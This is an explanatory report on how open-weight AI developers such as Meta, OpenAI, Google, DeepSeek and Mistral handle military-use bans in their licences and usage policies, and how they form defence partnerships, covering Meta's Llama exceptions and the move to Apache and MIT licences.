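# Military-use restrictions and defence partnerships at open-weight AI developers

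## What are open weights, usage policies and defence partnerships?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Meta and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral AI in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China publish models this way, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two in August 2025. Some of these developers have forbidden military use in their models' terms. Armed forces want the models anyway, and several developers now supply them. Meta has both forbidden military use of its Llama models and supplied them to armed forces. Whether a company can release a model publicly, keep it from armed forces in general and still supply a particular defence ministry depends on what people can do with the weights once they have them, and on which legal document, if any, contains the ban.

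### What a person can do with the weights

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by running it through millions or billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, in which a program feeds the model a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. The weights are stored in a file. Michael Dolan, a legal executive at the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, says in TechTarget's June 2026 article *A legal minefield* that the file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it".

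Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. Ordinary laptops can have that much memory. The larger model needs a single data-centre chip.

The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, adapts it to a language, a profession or a weapon system at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards the developer trained in, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The holder can then share the altered version, just as they could share the original.

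According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, developers lose control over how a model is used once they release its weights. Users can customise the model beyond what the developer intended, and the developer cannot moderate what they do or revoke their access. Because people run the model on their own machines, the developer never receives their data, which NTIA considers a benefit for hospitals and banks but an obstacle to detecting misuse. Deleting the weights from Hugging Face does not reverse the release, since people who already have them can share them by other means. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party controls distribution.

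NTIA notes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which legal takedown requests can target. This is a real limit on a small company, but much less of one on an army with its own data centres.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user sends a request over the internet and gets back only the answer. The developer can log each request, refuse some of them and close accounts. A cloud company can also download an open-weight model and host it for its own customers, in which case the cloud company, not the developer, can log and block requests. OpenAI, for instance, does not serve its gpt-oss models through its own service. It tells users to run them on infrastructure they control or go through a hosting provider.

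*Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies published by the law firm Cooley in August 2026, warns that an organisation running an open-weight model itself takes over the security, monitoring and content safeguards that a hosted provider would otherwise handle. The developer often makes no promise to cover legal claims. This is a reason for a business to hesitate, but a defence ministry may see the same transfer of responsibility as the main attraction.

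### Licence, policy, service terms, contract

A company's "rules" on military use can take at least four forms, which involve different parties and have different consequences, though news reports tend to treat them as one text. OpenAI has issued all of them, so its documents are useful examples.

The licence is the permission that comes with the weights. The developer grants it to everyone who receives a copy, usually strangers, and nobody signs anything. Apache 2.0 is the most common licence for open-weight models and the one OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Its users need not formally accept the terms, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. A user who breaks a licence condition risks losing the permission, and the developer can then sue. The suit might fail, because weights may not be protected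 by copyright.

An acceptable-use policy lists the purposes for which a model may not be used. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and found them in the terms of online services and in the licences to weights. The location matters a great deal because a policy is binding only when a licence or contract makes it a condition. Meta's licence for Llama incorporates its policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website, but it releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and leaves the policy out of the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany each download, so someone can download Qwen and comply with everything attached to it without learning that the policy exists.

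Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106, about a fifth, came with an acceptable-use policy, while 307, or 61%, had a licence that allows any purpose. Most popular open-weight models therefore have no binding ban on military use, or on anything else. OpenAI's gpt-oss is similar in substance. It has a *Usage Policy*, but the only operative term is that users agree to "comply with all applicable law".

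The terms of a hosted service are an ordinary contract with the provider, which the customer accepts by clicking "I agree" or signing an order form. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement requires customers to follow OpenAI's policies and to make their own users follow them. If a customer does not, OpenAI may suspend access, without notice where necessary. It may also terminate the agreement if a serious breach goes uncorrected for thirty days, which ends the customer's rights immediately. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, and forbid national-security and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss, whose weights it has released, is a single sentence that imposes almost no restrictions.

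A government contract is negotiated between two named parties, and its terms can differ from those the public sees. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work to the US Department of War, the defence department's current name for itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces some of the clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons bars the system from directing them independently wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, so it largely repeats existing limits. OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the models: only through the cloud, with its own safety filters running and its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

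The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so outsiders cannot check the company's description of it.

A public policy that forbids weapons does not legally contradict a contract that allows every lawful purpose. OpenAI's public policy provides for case-by-case exceptions, under written terms, for named partners. A developer that releases its weights under a restrictive licence can also permit one party to do what it forbids to everyone else, as Meta did with Llama. A published ban applies to the general public, so it is weak evidence of what any particular army may do.

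### Why an open source licence cannot contain a military ban

A permissive licence allows any use on light conditions, typically that anyone who redistributes the work keeps the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 and MIT, both written for software, are the familiar examples. The Linux Foundation has since produced OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models. According to White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, it grants its rights with no restrictions on field of use. Nvidia, which used to write its own licence terms, has adopted OpenMDW.

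A use restriction is a licence term that forbids particular purposes. A licence that contains one is not open source as the Open Source Initiative uses the phrase. That non-profit, founded in 1998, approves licences against a ten-point test, which it explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Point 5 rules out discrimination against persons or groups, so a licence cannot exclude an army. Point 6 rules out restrictions on any field of endeavour, so it cannot exclude warfare. The stated reason for point 6 is to stop licences that shut out commercial users, and the examples given are business and genetic research, but the rule covers every field. The organisation accepts that this permits harmful uses. When asked whether an author can stop "evil people" from using a program, Open Source Initiative staff answer no, because "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom,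 too."

A licence that allowed military use only to those who first registered with the developer would also fail. The organisation does not accept restrictions that take an extra step to remove, and it names registration as an example. The rights must also pass to everyone who later receives a copy, without a further agreement.

Civil Software Licenses, a project that offers licences excluding the defence industry, disputes the argument about evil people. It concedes that its licences probably fail the definition, and proposes the name "civil open source" for its approach. On the other side, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the use restrictions in custom AI licences may be well meant in some cases but are hard to interpret. A one-line ban on military use, for example, treats a field hospital's translation tool the same as a targeting system.

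Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses cannot take effect alongside it. A company that wants an enforceable ban therefore has to put it in a custom licence and give up the open source label. The G7's digital ministers adopted a typology in May 2026 that makes the same distinction. It uses "Open Weights AI" for models under an open source licence and "Weights Available AI" for downloadable models with use restrictions (G7, 2026). Most people use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model the public can download. That looser sense is more useful for discussing military bans, because the G7's narrower category excludes every model whose licence contains one. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed, split evenly between the open-source-licensed and use-restricted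 groups.

A restriction in a custom licence can also be lost when one user passes the model to another. Google's terms for its Gemma models, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), required anyone passing on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. It found that in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's makers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing on permissive terms. A contractor who gets a model after several such transfers may therefore receive a licence that omits the original ban.

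### What a defence partnership looks like

The simplest defence partnership is a direct contract between a developer and a defence ministry. France's armed forces ministry announced one with Mistral in January 2026. The armed forces and affiliated bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use it, according to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (The Star, 2026), a Reuters report. The models will run on France's own infrastructure. The agreement also covers software and services, which helps to explain why a ministry would sign a contract with a company that lets people download many of its models for free. On 1 May the US defence department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, for "lawful operational use". TechSpot saw the inclusion of two of them, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection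 AI, as a sign of a push towards open models, and reported that Nvidia's deal centres on its downloadable Nemotron family.

The eight companies named in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which represent another way for models to reach the military. A cloud company or defence contractor takes a model that another developer trained and supplies it to the military as part of a larger system. If the licence is permissive, the supplier needs nothing further from the developer, who may not hear of the arrangement. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a note from a Georgetown University research centre on a WIRED report, describes significant interest from the US military and its contractors in OpenAI's downloadable models because they promise secure, offline and customisable systems.

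Partnerships of either kind can produce a custom model. Mistral has said it will fine-tune its models on French defence data. Outsiders can do the same without a partnership. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Its developers tested it on four question sets they had assembled themselves, covering combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship hosted model, in all but two comparisons, and its scores on general tests barely fell. The military tests measure knowledge rather than performance in the field, so the results are modest evidence of military usefulness, but they are good evidence that a freely downloadable model can be adapted for military use with little difficulty.

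EdgeRunner is designed for air-gapped devices, which have no connection to outside networks, at the "edge", where the soldiers are. In its contract with the Department of War, OpenAI refused to put its hosted models on edge devices, because that is where someone could use them in autonomous weapons. The refusal does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models, and four months earlier a third party had adapted one of them for such devices. That model is much weaker than the hosted ones, which is presumably part of why OpenAI was willing to release it.

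The central difficulty is that a developer cannot withdraw a model once customers have downloaded its weights. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. If it has published the weights, it can end the licence, cancel the contract and delete the file from every site it controls, but the customer's copy will still work. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) makes this point about models found to be unsafe after release, and it applies equally to models held by an army that the developer would rather not serve.

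## How did Meta let the US military use Llama while its policy forbade it?

In November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national-security agencies, and their contractors, could use Llama, its family of downloadable language models. Llama's public use policy prohibited military use both before and after the announcement. Because Meta had written the ban, it could exempt anyone it chose. It granted exemptions through a blog post and dealings with particular companies, without changing the policy.

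### What the Llama policies forbid

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence, with a list of prohibited uses attached. Under the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or allow others to use it, for activities that risk death or bodily harm. The first examples are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same entry covers anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons, military equipment and related technical information.

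This is a broad ban. It treats any use "related to" the military as an example of the dangerous activity, so it probably covers even a model that sorts an air force's invoices, although the heading is about death and injury. The ITAR reference widens the ban further. A civilian engineering firm that gives Llama a fighter jet's repair manual is probably in breach, since such manuals usually count as controlled technical information. Users also promise not to let others use the model for these purposes, so a company that builds a Llama tool for an army breaks the policy even if its own staff never use the tool.

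Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, from April 2024, has the same military entry, word for word. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from April 2025, extends the entry to materials and activities subject to two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. The addition hardly affects armies, which the word "military" already excluded. Llama 4 users also may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", a change from the Llama 3 text that might matter more. A defence team that fine-tuned Llama 4 to stop it refusing questions about weapons would probably breach this clause as well as the military one, so a permission that lifted only the military ban might not be enough.

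The licence incorporates the policy, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of the licence. In the Llama 3.2 licence, the sentence that incorporates the policy also requires users to obey trade laws.

### The exception of November 2024

Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, announced the exception on 4 November 2024. The partners included the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the cloud providers Microsoft and Oracle, and the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir (Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*). The exception also covered US defence and national security agencies in general.

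Clegg gave examples of the partners' work. Oracle was adapting Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and more accurately. Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyse data. Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning it for national-security teams to use in missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

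Meta's exception covered planning operations as well as maintenance paperwork. Planning operations is plainly warfare, which the policy bans by name, so Meta was lifting a central part of the ban for these users. An exception for maintenance paperwork alone could have been seen as correcting a ban that Meta had drafted too broadly.

Scale AI launched its version, Defense Llama, on the same day. Scale trained Llama 3 further on material including military doctrine and international humanitarian law, and offered the result inside controlled US government systems. Llama 3's licence prohibited military use, so Scale needed Meta's consent to offer the product lawfully. EdgeRunner's developers did not need such consent when they adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss for soldiers in 2025, because OpenAI had released that model under Apache 2.0.

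In June 2025, Meta increased its stake in Scale, paying $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and made Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The deal came about seven months after the exception, and Scale was the contractor that had taken Llama furthest into military work.

Meta made a similar exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. In September 2025 it extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions.

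Meta did not add these exceptions to the policy. It could have done so at any time, since each version refers users to Meta's website for the most recent copy. The Llama 3 policy was still on the site, with its military ban unchanged, after Meta launched its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026. Neglect is a less likely explanation for the Llama 4 policy, which Meta issued for a new model five months after Clegg's post. That policy kept the ban and did not mention that some armed forces were exempt. OpenAI's usage policy at least states that the company can approve national-security work. Someone who read only the Llama policy would wrongly conclude that the US Army may not use the model.

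An answer on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* help page, as it stood in August 2026, comes closest to a public procedure for exceptions. Meta invites any "government agency, government partner, or other entity" whose intended use the licence or policy currently prohibits to email a detailed request, and promises to consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". It gives no criteria and no deadline for a reply. These documents show that exceptions exist, but not who holds them or on what conditions.

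### Contractors, allies and everyone else

A company that Clegg named, such as Lockheed Martin, is in the safest position, at least for the work it agreed with Meta. An American contractor that he did not name is less certain to have permission. The announcement also covered companies that support the agencies' work, and a subcontractor could argue that this includes it. If Meta sued, the company could cite the blog post as evidence of consent. A careful lawyer would still want written permission from Meta addressed to the client, which the help page offers a way to request.

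Delivering the finished system creates another difficulty. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must include a copy of the licence, as Meta explains on the same page, and the licence incorporates the usage policy. So a contractor that gives another company a Llama-based planning tool also passes on terms forbidding military use. The permission that lifts the ban is in the contractor's correspondence with Meta, so the company receiving the tool has to ask to see it and check whether it covers anyone besides the contractor.

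Whether an allied defence ministry may use Llama depends on the date, the country and the model. Britain's has had access since the first exception and Germany's since September 2025. Llama 4 also has a restriction unrelated to military use. Its models are multimodal, meaning that they take images as well as text, and under the Llama 4 policy Meta does not grant the licence's rights over such models to companies based in the European Union or to individuals living there. A German defence contractor may therefore have no right to build on Llama 4, even for a ministry that Meta allows to use Llama.

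The policy exempts end users of a finished product from its EU restriction, and Meta confirms that companies from outside the EU may sell such products there. Under the public terms, the German ministry can therefore get a Llama 4 system more easily from an American contractor than from a German one. Meta could waive the EU restriction too, but the public terms are awkward for European governments that want to depend less on American suppliers. The restriction is also easy to miss because it is in a separate clause from the military exception.

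The ban applies by default to countries Meta has not named, such as Brazil. Brazil's defence ministry can request permission, since the help page does not limit requests by nationality, but being a government does not exempt it from the ban. Meta applies the same rule to critical infrastructure. Without Meta's permission, a company may not use Llama to operate a power grid "regardless of government certifications", even if German law officially recognises it as an operator.

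The model still works if that ministry never asks for permission or is refused. It is the same file that Lockheed Martin uses, and Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people do with Llama after they download it. Chinese military-linked researchers had already built on an older Llama without permission, as Reuters reported a few days before Clegg's post. The exception therefore mattered most to companies that would have obeyed the ban, such as large American contractors with reputations to protect, government customers, and assets within reach of a US court. Those companies needed Meta's consent to sell military products built on Llama.

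### Meta's reasons and its critics

Clegg gave two reasons. He wrote that Meta, as an American company that owed its success partly to American values, wanted to help keep the United States and its closest allies safe and prosperous. He also predicted that the world would settle on a common open source standard for AI, and that infrastructure, manufacturing and finance would come to depend on it. He expected China to supply that standard if the United States did not, and thought military deployments would help establish the American version.

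Meyer suspected that Meta was also thinking about export controls. Congress was considering them for AI, and a company that gives its models away has an interest in showing Washington that they serve American forces. Meyer thought the announcement was aimed at the kind of reaction the Reuters story had provoked, but was not a rushed response to the story itself, because that many partnerships could not be arranged in a couple of days. Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, had cited the Chinese use of Llama as a reason for export controls.

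Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and its companies were releasing open models of their own. This is a fair estimate of the damage. Meyer agreed that the version was far from the leading edge, and it was not clear that anyone was using the resulting tool. But the reply doesn't address the other half of the complaint, that the Chinese researchers were among the people the ban was supposed to stop.

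Open source advocates objected to Meta calling Llama "open source", a phrase that Clegg's post used thirteen times in its body. Meta did not disclose Llama's training data and restricted how people could use the model. Either was enough to fail the definitions of open source AI that the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation had just published. The exception arguably weakened Meta's claim further, because the Initiative's older definition of open source software rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and Meta now allowed some armies uses that it forbade to others.

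Clegg in effect claimed the term "open source" for Meta's way of releasing models and treated it as the approach America should champion. This is a political argument and doesn't answer the complaint that Llama fails to meet the definition of open source. Meta has since come close to conceding the point. On its help page, it responds to the question of whether Llama models are open source without saying yes or no, and describes the licence as "a bespoke commercial license".

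The exception also changes what the ban means as an ethical commitment. The policy lists military use among activities that risk death or bodily harm, and a weapon does the same harm whichever army fires it. Clegg's appeal to democratic values suggests a possible reply, that force is more likely to be justified when accountable governments use it. Many people believe this, and a company could base a policy on it by listing the governments it trusts and limiting what even they may do. Meta's policy forbids military use by everyone, so readers cannot learn from it what distinction Meta draws in practice.

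### From Llama to Muse

After Llama 4 got a poor reception, Meta reorganised its AI work under Wang. In April 2026 the new group released Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as a clean break from Llama. Meta did not release the weights, so people could use the model only through Meta's products and services, and Meta could deny a military customer access. Many developers who had built projects on Llama worried that Meta had abandoned them, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include open models.

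The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August 2026. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, which *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) summarises. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Chinese open models, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, were getting close to the best American ones. He thought blocking foreign models would not work, so Washington should instead remove the obstacles that American open models face, including the disadvantages in training data. Much of this is Clegg's case from 2024, with competition against China at its centre. Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

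Meta changed the licence when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these releases closely, welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* lists the terms that were removed: the threshold above which very large companies had to ask Meta for a licence, the conditions on redistribution, and the acceptable-use annex. That annex had contained the military ban.

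Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that accompanies one version of the download, lists as out of scope only uses that break the law, including trade laws, and uses that the Apache licence prohibits. It does not list military use. However, its advice on responsible use refers readers to a "Usage Policy". Baseten, a company that hosts models for others, also describes Muse Glimmer as subject to a usage policy, which seems to contradict Futurum Group.

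Futurum Group is right about what binds the user. Meta put every file in the release under Apache 2.0, and, as Chae and colleagues argue, a separate usage policy is very unlikely to take back rights that the licence grants. An army or its contractor can fine-tune Muse Glimmer for any lawful purpose without contacting Meta. The smaller compressed version, a file of about 17 gigabytes, runs on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and needs no network connection.

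Futurum Group gives a commercial explanation for Meta's choice of licence. Meta earns its money from advertising and was never going to sell much access to a model of this size, so giving it away cost almost nothing. The licence suits computer makers, software vendors and systems integrators, which will not build a product on a model with conditions attached. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* adds that businesses facing rising AI bills wanted more control over their models. Nothing suggests that Meta chose the licence to please armed forces, but many large defence contractors are systems integrators and benefit as much as anyone. Meta kept its ban on military use through three generations of Llama, while exempting chosen partners, and dropped it for this model because it wanted a simpler licence.

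Meta released the larger model on different terms on 15 October, keeping Zuckerberg's promise, and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the model he had promised. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta built it for coding and for long tasks done with little supervision. It can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, so a military unit could keep the whole system in one room. Several cloud companies offer the weights for download or host the model for their customers.

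Meta published these weights under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. The word "many" implies that others must pay or ask permission, much as the Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence. That restriction is enough to keep the model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although Constellation Research had reported in August that it would go open source.

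Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open named no usage policy and did not mention military use. Its safety section covers extra training to make the model refuse harmful requests and tests for the most severe risks. Clegg's post showed how little Meta's announcements can reveal about its terms, and a custom licence can impose a military ban through one sentence that incorporates a usage policy, as the Llama 3.2 licence does. The announcement therefore does not settle whether the ban came back with Muse Spark Open, and a defence contractor has to check the Muse Model License and anything it incorporates.

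Unsloth, a company that repackages models to run on smaller machines, published a converted copy of the model on Hugging Face as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. The page for that copy still lists the Muse Model License, so people who get the model there will know which terms to read.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. A defence buyer who wants that model has to deal with Meta directly, but one who can use the much smaller Muse Glimmer can download it today without telling Meta.

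## What do other open-weight developers' rules say about military use, and how have they changed?

Meta banned military use in its licence and then exempted particular militaries. Most other developers that publish weights have no such ban. Among OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese company MiniMax, only MiniMax still forbids military use in the licences of its newest open-weight models. DeepSeek dropped its ban when it changed licences. OpenAI had a ban for its hosted models, deleted it, and later required customers to get approval for national-security work instead. Google's well-known promise not to build weapons applied to Google's own conduct. Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba never put a military ban in their main open-weight licences.

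### OpenAI and Google rewrote their policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Two days later, Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that OpenAI had removed the reference to the military.

The new version of OpenAI's policy barred users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons development as an example of prohibited harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*. Planning an air strike might therefore still have breached the policy, depending on how one read "harm", but summarising invoices for an air force was now fairly clearly allowed. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix would not say whether the clause on harming others ruled out military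 use in general.

Felix said the rewrite was meant to make the document clearer, with universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. OpenAI's changelog for the policy gives much the same reason and does not mention the military. This explains why a company might shorten a long document, but not why it would cut that particular phrase, which was already short and easy to understand. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, written a few months later, says OpenAI reportedly made the change to ease partnerships with militaries.

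OpenAI later restricted use again, but in a different way. An October 2025 copy of its policy forbids national-security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". This approval rule works like the exceptions Meta grants by email. The OpenAI policy in force since 20 November 2026 extends the rule to law enforcement.

OpenAI's November policy incorporates its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which describes what the company will approve. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that the same operation can count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, so a line between the two would not separate acceptable from unacceptable uses.

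It also does not rule out targeting. Systems that automate large parts of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny". Humans do not have to approve each action the system takes, but they must make informed decisions about the conditions of its use, such as the type of target, how long the system may operate and over what area. This could allow a weapon to pick individual targets within limits an officer has set in advance, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who judges whether those limits are tight enough.

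OpenAI expects to work with the United States and its allies because it thinks democracies need capable AI to defend themselves and to govern the technology. It also considers human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular project, so being an ally is not enough. But it concedes that some important allies may not fit a framework based on democracy, and that strategic alignment may count in those cases.

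OpenAI's usage policies govern its "services" and don't apply to the weights it has published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists only Apache 2.0 and a separate gpt-oss usage policy, in which OpenAI asks users to obey the law, as the terms for the two downloadable models. An army that wants OpenAI's best model has to satisfy the company about human judgement and oversight, but it can download gpt-oss without telling OpenAI and use it for targeting if its own law allows. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving military use out of the gpt-oss terms, though a ban would have been hard to attach to Apache 2.0 in any case.

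Google's change attracted more attention than OpenAI's and had less to do with users. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew its contract and published its AI Principles. These listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025.

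In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Nick Clegg had made nearly the same case for Llama three months earlier. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, Google gave a reason that bears on military work, though the post did not discuss the deleted list.

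Google's list was a promise about what Google itself would build and sell, so withdrawing it did not change what users of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, were allowed to do. From February 2024, those users were bound by the Gemma terms of use and the accompanying prohibited-use policy. The policy banned illegal, malicious and harmful activity in general terms but had no entry for armies or warfare. It was therefore unclear whether lawful military uses were allowed, and a cautious contractor might have worried about the policy's wording on violence.

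Google resolved the doubt in April 2026 by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. It promoted the new licence to developers in general, as giving them more freedom and control. Its defence business has centred on Gemini, its closed model. The Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, five months after Google removed the list, and made a government version of Gemini available to Pentagon staff that December.

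### DeepSeek replaced its licence

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had one of the broadest bans. Version 1.0 of its own licence, dated 23 October 2023, barred use of its models "For military use in any way" (DeepSeek, 2023). Meta's policy lists military use as an example under a heading about death and bodily harm, so a user could argue that harmless office work for a military falls outside the ban. DeepSeek's licence lists military use as a separate restriction, so that argument is not available.

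The licence also extended the ban to "derivatives", which DeepSeek defined to include models trained on its model's outputs, a technique called distillation. It prohibited using the model's output in ways that broke any term of the licence. Anyone who passed the model on, or offered it as an online service, had to include the same restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the next user. On paper, a defence contractor therefore could not run the model, train a smaller one on its outputs, or buy either from someone else.

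DeepSeek explained in the preamble that it restricted some uses because it wanted both open and responsible use, and wanted to be able to enforce the licence if people misused the model. It gave no reason for the military entry. Much of the rest of the list closely follows the Responsible AI Licences, a family of standard licences that allow free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. The widely used version of that list has no military entry, so DeepSeek probably added this one itself.

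DeepSeek began to drop that licence fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence. The DeepSeek repository on Hugging Face shows that the licence file was added the same day. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces the press release in English. In it, DeepSeek wrote that it had based its own licence on industry practice, but that experience had shown non-standard licences could add to developers' "cognitive burden". It said it would use MIT for all its repositories from then on, including weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025) gives the same explanation, citing the Chinese outlet iThome.

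DeepSeek's press release says that users no longer face restrictions on commercial use or need to apply for permission, but it doesn't mention that military use is now allowed too. Perhaps DeepSeek didn't think much about the military-use ban and dropped it only because it was replacing the licence that contained it. Meta's ban disappeared in the same way the following year, when the company put Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Both companies were responding to developers who disliked custom licences, and neither argued publicly that the ban had been wrong.

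DeepSeek's switch to the MIT licence took longer than its announcement suggests. V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is based, kept the custom licence until DeepSeek released an improved version under MIT on 24 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). DeepSeek did not announce that release, and Simon Willison was the first to report it. A contractor who still has the V3 weights from December 2024 therefore has a copy that came with a military ban, while the March weights have none.

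DeepSeek has kept to the MIT licence since then. The technical documentation for V4, released in April 2026, includes a short table headed "Acceptable Use Policy" (DeepSeek, 2026). It lists the terms of service for access through DeepSeek's own servers and only the MIT licence for the weights, so DeepSeek in effect has no use policy for people who download the model.

DeepSeek's rules for its hosted service do not mention the military either. Its terms, last updated in March 2026, forbid content that facilitates violence and "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek could use these rules to close a weapons designer's account even though they do not specifically ban military use, because it reserves the right to judge whether a use could cause harm.

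### Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba left military use out of their licences

Mistral released its first models, including Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0 in 2023, so it allowed military use from the start. Its hosted service had stricter terms. Klyman found that these prohibited 38 uses as of April 2024, including weapons-related content, which was more than most other open developers' policies. The same paper lists Mixtral among models that have no acceptable-use policy. Both entries are correct because the terms applied to customers who paid Mistral to run Mixtral, but not to people who downloaded it.

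From May 2024, Mistral also released the weights of some models, including Codestral and Mistral Large 2, under more restrictive licences that allowed only research or other non-production use. Any organisation that wanted to use these models in production, including a defence ministry, had to buy a commercial licence, but the terms did not single out armed forces. Mistral released a later flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

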